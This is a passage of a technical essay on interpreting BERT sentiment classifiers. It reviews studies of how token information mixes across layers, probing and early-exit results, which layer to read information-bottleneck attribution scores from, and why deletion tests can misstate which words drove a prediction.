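BERT starts mixing information between words in its early layers. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) trained simple classifiers to recognise a sentence's construction, the pattern formed by its verb and the verb's arguments. From layer 2 onwards, the classifiers were highly accurate when given only the vector of the subject, the verb or the object, so each of these vectors held information about the whole sentence.

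### Tracing a vector back to its token

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, tested whether the original token can still be identified from a mixed vector. They ran 408 pairs of sentences (21,723 tokens) through BERT-base without fine-tuning. For each layer, they trained a linear map to estimate the original embedding from a hidden vector, then checked which embedding in the same text was closest to the estimate.

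Even after the last layer, this lookup identified 93% of the tokens correctly. The task is made easier by having to choose from only the 50 or so tokens of one text rather than from BERT's whole vocabulary. The embeddings also include each token's position, which could help identify it. Brunner and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, since earlier work had found that BERT drops much of the positional information after layer 3.

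The way BERT represents a token's identity changes with depth. When compared without the trained map, the hidden vectors stay close to their tokens' embeddings only up to about layer 4. A map trained on layer 1 identifies fewer than 70% of tokens when applied to layers 11 and 12.

Brunner and colleagues also measured how much each token contributes to a hidden vector. They took the gradient of the vector at position j after layer l with respect to the embedding xᵢ of every token, and divided the size of each gradient by the total:

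cᵢⱼ = ‖∂hⱼˡ / ∂xᵢ‖ / Σ ‖∂hⱼˡ / ∂xₘ‖, summed over all tokens m

| After layer | Median contribution of a position's own token | Positions where another token contributes more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

A token's own share in the last layer is still more than five times the 1.9% it would get from an equal split among the about 53 tokens in each text. Most of the rest comes from nearby words, although distant words gain influence in deeper layers.

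Like other plain gradients, these shares can miss a token whose effect has levelled off. They also don't show how much of the surviving identity is due to the residual connections, because Brunner and colleagues didn't separate the two routes.

As in the simplified model, the results of the two experiments are compatible. One can usually tell which word a hidden vector belongs to, even though most of the influence on it comes from other words. Labelling the tenth vector with the tenth word in a heat map is therefore reasonable, but a high score there may be due to neighbouring words.

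### What attention weights describe in deeper layers

Mixing also affects methods that use attention weights, such as AttCAT and Grad-SAM. In *Telling BERT's Full Story*, Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) applied the gradient measure to single attention heads, again using BERT-base without fine-tuning, on 1,800 sentence pairs from MNLI. For each head, they computed the share of the output that depends on each vector entering the head, and the share that depends on each original token.

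The attention weights had a correlation above 0.85 with the first set in 90% of the heads. With the second set, the correlation was below 0.5 for most heads after only four layers, and the median was below 0.25 in the last four layers. A weight of 0.4 on "wonderful" in layer 10 therefore means that the head takes 40% of its average from the vector at that position, which by then contains much besides the word itself.

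Pascual and colleagues found, for example, that the vector at the separator token contains context from the whole text. Many heads direct most of their attention to this token, so they draw on many words even though they seem to use little of the text.

Pascual and colleagues used only texts of up to 64 tokens because longer ones raise another problem. Each head in BERT-base works with 64 dimensions, and Brunner and colleagues had proved that if a text has more tokens than that, infinitely many sets of attention weights produce exactly the same output. For a film review of 292 tokens, a position's weights can vary in at least 227 independent ways without changing the head's output. Part of an attention map for such a review may therefore have no effect on the prediction.

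### Losing a token's identity and rebuilding it

Voita and colleagues (2019) found in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* that information about a token's identity can return after declining, whereas in the simplified model a token's share of its own vector can only fall.

They trained transformers of the same design on three tasks: translation, predicting the next word, and masked language modelling, the task BERT learns in pre-training. They collected the hidden vectors of five million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens. Mutual information is hard to estimate for vectors with hundreds of dimensions, so they grouped the vectors into clusters and measured how much a vector's cluster reveals about its token.

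In the next-word model, information about the current token fell from layer to layer, and in the translation model it fell much less. In the masked model, it fell at first but recovered in the top two layers. A second test, which checked whether a vector's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word, gave a very similar curve.

The training task may explain this pattern. A masked model has to predict the original token at positions where the input may be a mask or a random word, so it can't simply copy the input. Its lower layers gather context, and its upper layers use that context to predict the token. Voita and colleagues point out that a whole layer could not recover lost information in this way, and they infer that the extra information at a position comes from other positions.

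That inference is plausible but not certain, because the clusters capture only the coarse differences between vectors. The token's identity might have been present throughout and only become more prominent at the top. Brunner and colleagues' results suggest that this is at least partly what happened. Their trained map could identify most tokens at every depth in BERT, and its success rate declined gradually instead of dipping and recovering. The two studies also used different models, so they don't settle how much of the identity leaves a position and returns.

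### How easily a classifier can read the label

A later layer can make the label easier to predict without adding any information. Suppose one number is 1 if a phrase contains "not" and −1 if it doesn't, and another is 1 for "good" and −1 for "bad". Together they determine whether "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad" are praise. But a linear classifier, which can only weight the two numbers and compare the sum with a threshold, gets at most three of the four right. If a layer multiplies the numbers, the classifier can get all four right, because the product is −1 for praise and 1 otherwise.

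Researchers measure what a layer holds with probes, small classifiers trained on the layer's vectors while the model stays unchanged. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) probed four language models for sentiment and found accuracies of 81% to 89% from the embeddings alone, before any layer had run. In Dream, the best of the four, accuracy rose from 88.5% at the embeddings to 97.6% at layer 13 of 28. Much of sentiment evidently depends on which words occur, and the layers add further information.

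The results are different when only the vector at a single position is used. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) tried to identify one of seven emotions from individual vectors. At the embeddings, accuracy was only at chance, about 14%, because one token's embedding contains no information about the rest of the text. Accuracy peaked at layer 14 of 28 in a Llama model and at layer 27 of 36 in a Qwen model.

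Other studies also find that the best layer comes before the last one. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) reports that sentiment is easiest to detect in the middle layers of Llama models. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) took text representations from every layer of several models, including BERT, and compared them on 32 tasks such as classification and clustering. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last, with average gains of 2 to 16 percentage points.

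These results undermine the assumption that the last layer has the richest representation. Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer can become too specialised in the pre-training task, which agrees with Voita and colleagues' finding that the top layers of a masked language model return to predicting individual tokens. The pattern doesn't hold for all transformers. In four of the five image models that Skean and colleagues examined, accuracy rose until the final layers. The exception was trained to predict the next patch of an image.

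Skean and colleagues also report that BERT compresses text very little, while Pythia, a left-to-right model, compresses it strongly in the middle layers. They measure compression by the entropy of the directions in which a text's token vectors spread out. For 13 tokens, the entropy is zero if all the vectors point the same way and ln 13, about 2.56, if they are equally long and at right angles to one another. A low value means that the vectors have become similar, but the text may still be recoverable from them. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that models like Pythia can compress text in this sense without losing any information. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) criticizes layer studies more generally for using many such measures and seldom comparing them on the same models and tasks.

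A probe also can't show that the model uses the information the probe recovers. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) states this limit for its own sentiment probes on a Qwen model.

### Stopping at an early layer

Most of these studies used models that nobody had fine-tuned for the task. Xin, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *DeeBERT*, asked how early the label becomes readable in a BERT classifier that has been through fine-tuning. Their aim was to save computing time:

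1. Fine-tune BERT in the usual way, with one classifier after the last layer.
2. Freeze BERT and train an additional classifier after each of the other layers.
3. Run a new text through the layers one at a time, and stop as soon as a classifier is confident enough.

A classifier is confident when the entropy of its predicted probabilities is below a threshold. With two classes and a threshold of 0.2 nats, a text exits if the more likely class has a probability of 0.96 but continues to the next layer if it has 0.90. Because BERT is frozen in step 2, the additional classifiers show what can be read from the layers of an ordinary fine-tuned model.

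The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy BERT-base lost on the film-review sentences of SST-2 and the sentence pairs of MNLI and RTE, at three thresholds per dataset.

| Dataset | Accuracy with all layers | High threshold for confidence | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.6% | −0.2 (21% of time saved) | −0.6 (40%) | −2.1 (47%) |
| MNLI matched | 83.9% | 0.0 (14%) | −0.8 (25%) | −3.9 (37%) |
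| RTE | 69.9% | −0.4 (9%) | −0.6 (11%) | −3.2 (33%) |

Saving 40% of the time means running about seven of the twelve layers on average, so the model can classify the sentiment of most sentences about films well before the last layer. Inference between sentences needs more layers, as one would expect, because it depends on comparing words and not just on their tone.

When Xin and colleagues made every text stop at the same layer, accuracy in BERT-base rose fairly steadily with depth, though layer 11 added little. In BERT-large, the last several layers brought almost no improvement. These results differ from the mid-depth peak in Skean and colleagues' study, probably because fine-tuning trains the last layer for the label that the classifiers predict.

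Even when the verdict can be read from an earlier layer, layers 8 to 12 can still change the final [CLS] vector and therefore the prediction, so they remain relevant to an explanation.

### When BERT stops depending on a word

Neither probes nor early stopping show which words a layer still depends on. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP*, measured this with noise. Where IBA adds noise to a hidden layer and tries to preserve the prediction, they add it to the word embeddings and try to preserve the hidden layer. For each word i, they look for the largest noise level σᵢ that leaves the layer's output nearly unchanged, by minimising

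−Σ ln σᵢ + 1/(Kλ) × E‖Φ(x̃) − s‖² / σ_S²

Here, s is the layer's original output, Φ(x̃) is its output for the noisy text, σ_S² is the variance of the output, K is the embedding dimension, and λ sets how much the output may deviate. If adding a lot of noise to a word barely changes the output, the layer has discarded most of the word's information.

Guan and colleagues illustrate the result with a single sentence from SST-2 that praises a film. As the text passes through a fine-tuned BERT, information about words like "to" and "it" disappears first and information about "enough" disappears in the last layers, while "charm" and "memorable" remain. They also examined the final [CLS] vector for 100 sentences. It mostly retained words like "film", "little" and "comedy", while models without pre-training retained many words like "and" and "the".

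Guan and colleagues find that information decreases from layer to layer, while Nikolaou and colleagues find no loss, because the two studies set different standards. If replacing "to" changes a layer's output by a tiny amount, Nikolaou and colleagues would count the word as retained, because the layer still distinguishes the two texts. Guan and colleagues would count it as largely discarded. Their standard is more useful for attribution, because a tiny change in the vectors will usually have little effect on the prediction.

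De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) object in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* that methods which fit noise to one text at a time, including this one and IBA, discard too much. They trained a small network to decide whether a list of digits contains more 8s than 1s. A single 8 is enough to give the answer "more 8s", so a search for the smallest sufficient input keeps one 8 and drops everything else, even though the network had to count all the 8s and 1s. The two noise methods also gave low scores to some digits that the network had counted.

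Their alternative, DiffMask, has to decide from the hidden vectors which tokens are unnecessary:

1. A small network reads the hidden vectors up to a given layer and marks the tokens to remove.
2. A learned neutral vector replaces the embeddings of those tokens.
3. The original model runs on the altered text.
4. Training rewards the small network for removing many tokens, as long as the model's output stays close to the original.

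The small network learns from a whole dataset, so it can't search each text for a subset of words that happens to work. It can remove a word at layer 3 only if the vectors up to layer 3 indicate that the word doesn't matter.

De Cao and colleagues applied this to BERT-base, fine-tuned for sentiment on SST. They could remove 46.3% of the input tokens without lowering the F1 score, which was 37.9% before and 38.3% after. Articles, pronouns and punctuation could be removed from the start. Adjectives and nouns had to stay longer, and strongly positive or negative words stayed for more layers than neutral ones. This order is much the same as in Guan and colleagues' example, but it is averaged over the validation set.

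They also used a variant that removes hidden vectors instead of words. BERT could do without the [CLS] and separator tokens as inputs, but their hidden vectors were the most important. In the top layers, almost all the vectors at ordinary words were unnecessary, since their information had already moved elsewhere.

The last layer allows a rare test with a known answer, because the classifier uses only that layer's [CLS] vector. DiffMask gave this vector the highest score in 99% of the validation sentences, while IBA, as implemented by De Cao and colleagues, did so in only 71%.

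### What fine-tuning for sentiment changes

Fine-tuning changes some of BERT's layers more than others. When Guan and colleagues tracked their measure during training, it stayed fairly stable in BERT and changed only in the last several layers. De Cao and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Kovaleva and colleagues that also found the largest changes in the final layers.

This is probably because the two stages of training have different objectives. In pre-training, the top layers have to predict words at many positions, so each word's position needs to hold information that identifies the word. A sentiment classifier is trained only on the label, which it reads from [CLS]. It no longer has to reconstruct the words, and moving evidence such as "wonderful" to [CLS] improves its predictions. Lower layers that combine neighbouring words are useful for both tasks and can stay mostly unchanged.

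The twelfth layer outputs vectors at the word positions only because it applies the same parameters at every position. In the layers just below, the word positions still matter, but only for the information they can pass to [CLS].

The figures from Brunner and colleagues and from Pascual and colleagues describe BERT before fine-tuning. They are probably a good guide to the lower layers of a sentiment classifier. In the upper layers, a word's vector may contain less information about the word than the 93% figure suggests, because BERT no longer has to keep that information there during fine-tuning.

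## Which layer should the scores be read from?

If the upper layers of a sentiment classifier keep less information about individual words, scores from those layers should be a poorer guide to which words matter. In 2020, Jiang and colleagues took 1,000 random reviews from the IMDB test set, inserted the bottleneck after each of BERT-base's twelve layers in turn, and ran the deletion test on all twelve sets of scores.

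### The sweep over twelve layers

In general, scores from earlier layers produced larger drops in probability. The exceptions were layers 8 and 9, the only layers whose scores did better than layer 1's. Jiang and colleagues then used layer 9 for their main experiments on IMDB.

They offer a conjecture to explain each of these peaks. After layer 1, the tokens are still distinct, so the bottleneck probably captures the sentiment of each word on its own. For layers 8 and 9, they cite DeeBERT, where Xin and colleagues found that stopping at about this depth loses little accuracy, and infer that these layers hold a lot of information.

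The early-stopping argument explains only half of the pattern. If a classifier can predict the label from layer 9's output, it can generally do so from the outputs of layers 10 to 12 too, yet the scores from those layers are worse. By layer 9, the word positions may have taken in information from their context but not yet passed all of it on to [CLS]. That would explain the decline after layer 9, but it is also a guess, and it doesn't explain why layers 2 to 7 do worse than layer 1.

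The sweep across layers appears only as a set of curves, so the size of the differences is hard to judge. If the difference between two layers has a standard deviation of 0.2 across reviews, its average over 1,000 reviews has a standard error of about 0.006. Gaps of a few hundredths would then be real, but the order of two neighbouring layers could easily be due to chance.

The best layer may also depend on the task. In one of Jiang and colleagues' film reviews, "liked" and "intrigued" have the highest scores at most layers, and especially at layer 9. In their MNLI example, "never" stands out only from layer 7 onwards. This makes sense because "liked" suggests a positive review on its own, but the model has to compare two sentences to tell that "never" makes one contradict the other.

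For RTE, the small set of sentence pairs, they moved the bottleneck to layer 10 without giving a reason. A harder inference task might need a deeper layer, but MNLI is also an inference task and they left it at layer 9. If they picked layer 10 by trying all twelve, luck could have raised its score. With only 277 pairs and the same assumed spread, the best of twelve equally good layers would score about 0.02 above the average of the twelve, which is more than IBA's lead over integrated gradients on RTE.

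### Two thirds of the way up?

In their 2021 study of search results, Jiang and colleagues repeated the sweep on BERT-large. The middle layers gave the steepest curves at first, and layer 16 of 24 was the best. They note that this is two thirds of the way up, the same fraction as in BERT-base. In BERT-base, that fraction matches layer 8 of 12, but they used layer 9, which is three quarters of the way up.

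In the BERT-base sweep, early layers mostly beat later ones, whereas in the BERT-large sweep the middle layers did best. The task may explain the difference, since relevance depends on how a passage relates to a query, and by layer 1 the model has had only one attention step in which to compare them. But the models also differ in size, which could also be a cause, and two sweeps are too few to establish a general rule.

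### Why a flat curve can come from an informative layer

The search study also tracked how much of the total score goes to the special tokens at each layer. The results for 1,000 pairs of a query and a relevant passage were as follows:

| Layers of BERT-large | Score of [CLS] | Score of the separators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | falls | rises, with fluctuations |
| 7 to 16 | rises, with fluctuations | rises, with fluctuations |
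| 16 to 24 | rises to the highest of all tokens | falls |

The separator between the query and the passage scores slightly higher than the one at the end. Jiang and colleagues suggest that BERT needs the first separator to distinguish the two texts.

Studies of attention weights had found almost the opposite order, with heads attending to [CLS] in early layers and to the separators in later ones. Jiang and colleagues consider the findings compatible, because attention weights show which tokens a head attends to, while IBA estimates which information the prediction depends on. They conjecture that [CLS] first gives the other tokens some general context, that the middle layers then process syntax, and that after layer 16 [CLS] gathers the information used for the prediction.

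This shift towards [CLS] creates a problem for the deletion test, which in this study never removed special tokens. Suppose [CLS] has a score of 60 at some late layer, "million" has 10 and every other word has less. The test skips [CLS] and starts with "million". The probability may then fall slowly, even if the scores correctly show where the evidence is at that layer. Jiang and colleagues attribute the slow drop at layer 24 to this.

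Layer 24's [CLS] vector contains everything the classifier uses, so the layer's curve doesn't show that it is uninformative. A sweep of this kind shows only which layer's scores best predict the effect of deleting words. The 2020 paper mistakenly presents the sweep as evidence of which layer encodes the most meaningful information.

At the very last layer, there is also a second reason for the slow drop. Noise at the word positions can't affect the prediction there, so only the information penalty acts on their masks. The penalty closes all of them in much the same way, whatever the target class. For a small mask weight λ, the score of one activation is approximately

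KL ≈ λ² × (1 + z²/2)

where z is again the standardised activation. The ranking of the words then depends only on how unusual their vectors are. Jiang and colleagues' plots of the 20 highest-scoring tokens fit this account. At the other layers, these tokens are concentrated near the start of the passage, but at layer 24 most of them are in the middle.

Letting the test delete [CLS] wouldn't solve the problem. De Cao and colleagues found that BERT can do without [CLS] as an input token, although its hidden vector matters most, so the effect of deleting the token is weak evidence of how much the vector at layer 24 matters. Deleting [CLS] would also move another token into the position the classifier reads, which alone might lower the probability. The 2020 paper doesn't state whether its test could delete [CLS].

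A fairer test of a late layer would replace its highest-scored vectors with average ones and run only the layers above it. This would show whether the prediction depends on those vectors, but not which words of the review it depends on.

### Close to the input or close to the assumptions

In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, Zhang, Khakzar and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing a layer for IBA. Scores from early layers are easy to assign to parts of the input because these layers are close to it. But IBA assumes that activations are independent and normally distributed, which is less accurate near the input, so it overestimates the information there. The penalty is then too strong, so the optimisation removes too much. In one of their photographs, a broom that the network needs for its prediction gradually disappears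 from the heat map as they move the bottleneck towards the first layer.

Late layers fit the attribution methods' assumptions better, but their scores are harder to trace back to the input. In an image network, the score map from a late layer is smaller than the image and has to be enlarged, which blurs it. BERT keeps one vector per token at every layer, so its scores don't need enlarging, but each vector in a late layer also contains information from other tokens, which makes it similarly hard to assign a score to a single word.

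Their remedy, InputIBA, uses a late layer to find out what matters and then looks for it in the input:

1. Fit an ordinary IBA mask at a late layer.
2. Search for a noisy version of the input that produces the same distribution of activations at that layer as the masked activations. A generator proposes the noise, and a second network, the discriminator, tries to tell the two sets of activations apart.
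3. Fit a new mask on the input itself, with the noisy input from step 2 as the reference for measuring information.

The new reference changes the penalty. Write λ_G for the share of an input number that step 2 keeps, Λ for the new mask weight, and z for the standardised input. The penalty for that number is

KL = ln[(1 − λ_GΛ) / (1 − Λ)] + [(1 − Λ)² + z²(Λ − λ_GΛ)²] / [2(1 − λ_GΛ)²] − ½

This is the ordinary IBA formula when λ_G is 0, and the penalty is zero for any Λ when λ_G is 1. With Λ = 0.5 and z = 2, for example, the penalty is 0.818 nats for λ_G = 0 and 0.350 nats for λ_G = 0.5. Keeping input that the late layer depends on therefore adds little to the penalty, while keeping anything else adds as much as in ordinary IBA. The attribution comes from the mask Λ rather than the KL divergence, because the divergence would be lowest for the inputs that matter.

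On photographs, InputIBA did better than IBA on a deletion test and roughly matched it on an insertion test. When Zhang and colleagues deleted the highest-scored pixels first, the area under the curve of the network's output was 0.045 for InputIBA and 0.090 for IBA (lower is better). When they started from a blurred picture and inserted the highest-scored pixels first, the area was 0.710 for InputIBA and 0.713 for IBA (higher is better). Part of the gain in the deletion test may come from sharper maps, an advantage that wouldn't carry over to text.

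They also tested InputIBA on IMDB, but with a four-layer LSTM instead of BERT. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries a running state forward. They placed the IBA bottleneck after the last layer. In the review they print, IBA gives high scores to all the words, while InputIBA, LIME and integrated gradients pick out relevant ones. In another test, they masked random sets of words and checked whether the change in the output matched the sum of the masked words' scores. InputIBA had the highest correlation when they masked less than half of the text, and LIME also did well. InputIBA also identified important words in a deletion test.

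They conclude that IBA doesn't suit recurrent networks, because it assumes that a hidden position corresponds to an input position. The settings could also explain the poor results. They list a learning rate of 0.00005 for the hidden bottleneck on text, compared with 1 on images. If the optimiser was Adam and α started at 5, as in the image version, closing the mask would take roughly 200,000 steps. After the usual ten or so steps, the mask would still be open and every word would get a high score. But 0.00005 is also the learning rate of their image generator, so the figure may be a mistake in the paper.

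The failure of IBA on an LSTM is weak evidence about BERT, where IBA at layer 9 did find words that mattered. The trade-off probably does apply to BERT. The good result for layer 1 is compatible with it, because an overestimate that affects all tokens about equally doesn't change their order and so doesn't hurt the result of a deletion test. InputIBA might still improve on layer 9 in BERT, but it took 24 seconds per image. At that speed, the 25,000 IMDB reviews would take about a week, compared with ten hours for IBA.

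### The best layer changes with the other settings

If the size of the overestimate varies with depth, the best β may vary too, and a sweep that changes only the layer could be misleading. Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023) varied several settings together in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*. Their method, M2IB, applies the bottleneck to the image-caption model CLIP. CLIP has no class labels, so M2IB optimizes the mask for a caption to preserve the caption's similarity to the image instead of a class probability.

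They compared the eighth, ninth and tenth layers, with three values of β and three noise levels. To judge each setting, they replaced the highest-scored half of each caption with padding, fine-tuned CLIP on the result, and measured how much higher its loss was than after fine-tuning on intact data. The table shows the percentage increase for ordinary web captions at the highest noise level. A larger increase is better.

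| β | Eighth layer | Ninth layer | Tenth layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.49 | 11.29 | 13.85 |
| 0.1 | 13.31 | 13.26 | 18.16 |
| 0.01 | 12.96 | 8.99 | 11.72 |

The tenth layer gave the best result at β = 0.1, and the eighth did at the other two values of β. Across the whole grid, the tenth layer gave the highest result for web captions and both sets of images, and the eighth did for captions of chest X-rays. Each number is an average of only three runs, so some of the differences may be noise.

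According to Wang and colleagues, a bottleneck placed too early keeps the model from forming informative features, and one placed too late has little effect. They found that deeper layers usually did better, but they tested only three neighbouring layers, so their results can't show whether an early layer would do as well as layer 1 did on IMDB.

### One layer or many

Adding up scores from several layers avoids having to choose one. Han and colleagues tested how much this helps Contrast-CAT on BERT-base. They started with the second-to-last layer alone and added layers until they had all twelve, which made the average area under the curve of probability drops 1.52 times as large. Most of the gain came with the first three layers, though further layers helped a little.

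With all layers, Contrast-CAT averages 0.696 over the four sentiment datasets, so the second-to-last layer alone must give about 0.46. AttCAT, which sums all layers but doesn't subtract reference texts, averages 0.53 on the same datasets. Contrast-CAT with only the second-to-last layer therefore does worse than AttCAT, the method it was meant to improve.

Han and colleagues filter their scores with a deletion test, which complicates the comparison. When all layers are used, the filter alone raises the average from 0.556 to 0.696. Without it, the benefit of adding layers might be larger or smaller.

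The choice of layer to compare against matters more. Layer 11, the second-to-last, is a weak comparison because most of the evidence has probably moved out of the word positions by then. The experiment shows that using twelve layers works better than using layer 11, but not that it works better than using layer 8 or 9.

Grad-SAM averages over all heads in all layers, as *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) also describes it, although Han and colleagues also give it as an example of a method that relies on a single layer. Contrast-CAT's large lead over Grad-SAM is therefore not evidence for combining layers.

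A vision transformer with twelve layers gave similar results. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) introduced BiCAM, which combines attention, value vectors and gradients and sums the results from the last few layers. Su and Luo compared four choices on photographs, using overlap and faithfulness as measures. Overlap is how well the heat map matches the outline of the object. Faithfulness is the area between two curves, one for deleting the least important patches first and one for deleting the most important first.

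| Layers used | Overlap with the object | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 0.284 | 0.475 |
| Last 8 | 0.370 | 0.463 |
| Last 4 | 0.209 | 0.457 |
| Last 1 | 0.149 | 0.350 |

Su and Luo chose the last eight layers because these give the best overlap, and they describe the contribution of the first four as noise. But overlap measures plausibility, and using all twelve layers gives slightly better faithfulness. The first four layers may pick up background that the model uses.

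Faithfulness differs little between twelve, eight and four layers, and only the last layer alone is clearly worse. Changing the temperature, a setting that smooths the attention weights, moved faithfulness from 0.447 to 0.490, more than twice the difference between twelve, eight and four layers. As with Contrast-CAT, a few layers bring most of the benefit, but the results don't include a single middle layer for comparison.

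Hong and colleagues' method shares one mask weight per token across several layers to avoid relying on a single one, but it still requires choosing where the first bottleneck goes.

### What a practitioner can justify

Only the last layer's output at the word positions can be ruled out without an experiment, because a classifier that reads just [CLS] doesn't use it. Wall and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps from the final layer of a vision transformer can be nearly blank for this reason. But a popular Grad-CAM library reads the vectors at the start of a layer, before its attention step, so its "last layer" refers to vectors that can still influence [CLS]. BiCAM's result for the last layer is weak but not zero, because it scores what [CLS] takes from each patch during that layer's attention step.

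For IBA on a BERT-base sentiment classifier, layer 8 or 9 is a reasonable default, based on one sweep on one dataset. For other models and tasks, the search can start two thirds of the way up the network. At 1.4 seconds per review, a new sweep that scores 1,000 reviews at all twelve layers takes less than five hours, or about 14 hours with three values of β at each layer.

The sweep should use texts that are not in the final test. Jiang and colleagues drew their 1,000 reviews from the same 25,000 on which they later compared IBA with other methods. The overlap is only 4%, so it probably had little effect on the averages.

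Scoring some reviews at layer 1 as well as at the chosen layer is also worthwhile. If "wonderful" ranks high at both, the explanation doesn't depend much on the choice. If it ranks high only at layer 9, its position may have picked up evidence from its neighbours. Deleting the word together with those neighbours would help to check this. A published heat map should at least come with the layer, the point within the layer and the way layers are counted. Wang and colleagues count from zero, so their "layer 9" is the tenth.

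## Does a fall in probability show that the deleted words drove the prediction?

Jiang and colleagues used deletion tests to choose their layer and to compare IBA with other methods, so a lot depends on what a fall in probability proves. The reasoning looks simple: deleting "wonderful" lowered the probability of "positive", so "wonderful" helped to produce the prediction. But it relies on three premises:

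1. The probability falls if the model used the deleted word, and stays the same if it didn't.
2. Deletion removes the information in that word and changes nothing else.
3. The model treats the shortened text as it treats normal text.

None of them holds in general.

### Redundant words hide one another

Suppose a review contains six words of praise, each of which adds 1 to the gap between the two logits, and nothing else in the review matters. Deleting the words one by one has these effects:

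| Praise words deleted | Logit gap | Probability of "positive" | Drop from the latest deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.998 | |
| 1 | 5 | 0.993 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.029 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.072 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.150 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.231 |

In this example, six words each supply a sixth of the evidence for the prediction. Deleting one lowers the probability only from 0.998 to 0.993, and deleting five lowers it to 0.731. Deleting the last word then causes a drop about 55 times as large as deleting the first did. A word can therefore have real influence even when deleting it barely changes the probability.

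Measuring the logit gap solves the problem in this example, because the gap shrinks by 1 every time. It doesn't help when either of two words is enough to produce the prediction. Suppose the gap is 4 when a review contains "wonderful", "superb" or both, and 0 when it contains neither. If a review contains both, deleting either one changes nothing, so leave-one-out, which scores each word by the effect of deleting only that word, gives both a score of zero. Deleting both lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.50.

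A deletion test removes words cumulatively, so it can detect this kind of redundancy, but only if the ranking puts both words near the top. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." Without "great", the second sentence still shows that the review is positive, so they recompute the scores after each round of masking. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should rank "liked" at the top, and the next round will mask it.

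### Deletion changes what the other words mean

The classifier in the earlier LIME example gave "not bad" a probability of 0.8 of being positive, "bad" 0.1, "not" 0.4 and an empty text 0.5. Deleting "not" from "not bad" lowers the probability by 0.7, and deleting "bad" lowers it by 0.4. These drops don't measure separate contributions, because they add up to 1.1, which is more than the original probability of 0.8, and deleting both words lowers the probability by only 0.3.

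The separate drops are so large because each deletion also changes the role of the other word. Without "not", the word "bad" turns from part of a compliment into a complaint. The drop of 0.7 shows that "not" mattered in this phrase, but it doesn't show that the word is evidence of praise. On its own, "not" lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.4.

The order of deletion also affects the result. Deleting "not" first gives drops of 0, 0.7 and 0.3 after zero, one and two deletions, for an AOPC of 0.33. Deleting "bad" first gives drops of 0, 0.4 and 0.3, for an AOPC of 0.23. A method therefore scores better if it ranks "not" first, even though the prediction depends on the combination of the two words.

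Interactions can also make a ranking go out of date during the test. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from the question "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" and recomputed the leave-one-out scores each time. "Advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next, although they had removed only the lowest-scoring word in between.

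Feng and colleagues explain that a word can have little effect on the output but a large effect on how the output depends on other words. The first derivative with respect to the word is then small, but the second derivatives are large. Most deletion tests, including that of Jiang and colleagues, rank the tokens once and delete them in that order. After a few deletions, the scores may no longer describe the model's behaviour on the remaining text.

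### Why cutting words may disturb the model by itself

Training adjusts a model's outputs on texts like those in the training data, but puts little constraint on its outputs for other texts. Deleting "thin", "acting" and "wonderful" from the example review leaves "The plot is, but the is." BERT has no output for "not a review", because the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" must add up to one. If the probability of "positive" falls, the cause could be the loss of the words or the broken sentence.

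Feng and colleagues showed how strange a model's behaviour can be on such remnants. Their procedure, input reduction, works in the opposite direction from a test that deletes the top-ranked words:

1. Score each word with gradient times input.
2. Remove an unimportant word.
3. Repeat for as long as the prediction stays the same, and keep the shortest text that still produces it.

At each step they tried several of the least important words and kept the five most promising versions, in order to find the shortest remnants. They used three tasks with pairs of inputs, and shortened only one input in each pair. In SQuAD, the model answers a question about a paragraph. In VQA, it answers a question about a picture. In SNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then asked people to do the same tasks with 200 of the original or reduced examples:

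| Task | Average words left | People's accuracy on full inputs | On reduced inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.3 | 80.6% | 31.7% |
| VQA | 2.3 | 76.1% | 40.6% |
| SNLI, sentence follows | 1.5 | 76.4% | 27.7% |
| SNLI, neither | 1.5 | 55.4% | 52.7% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 1.5 | 76.2% | 60.6% |

The SQuAD figures are F1 scores, and the average of 1.5 words covers all three SNLI classes. The models gave the same answers as before, with slightly lower confidence on SQuAD and SNLI and higher confidence on VQA. In one case, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model's confidence in its correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People showed little preference between the remnants and randomly shortened texts of the same length.

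These models were older than BERT, and the reduced examples are extreme cases because the search selected for them. Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment analysis of IMDB reviews, but give no figures. *Adapt or Get Left Behind* (2019) later applied input reduction to BERT classifiers that judge the sentiment towards one aspect of a product or service. It found BERT's probabilities reliable enough for input reduction, because most of the reduced texts could be interpreted meaningfully. But this conclusion rests on how plausible the interpretations seemed, so it doesn't rule out similar problems in BERT.

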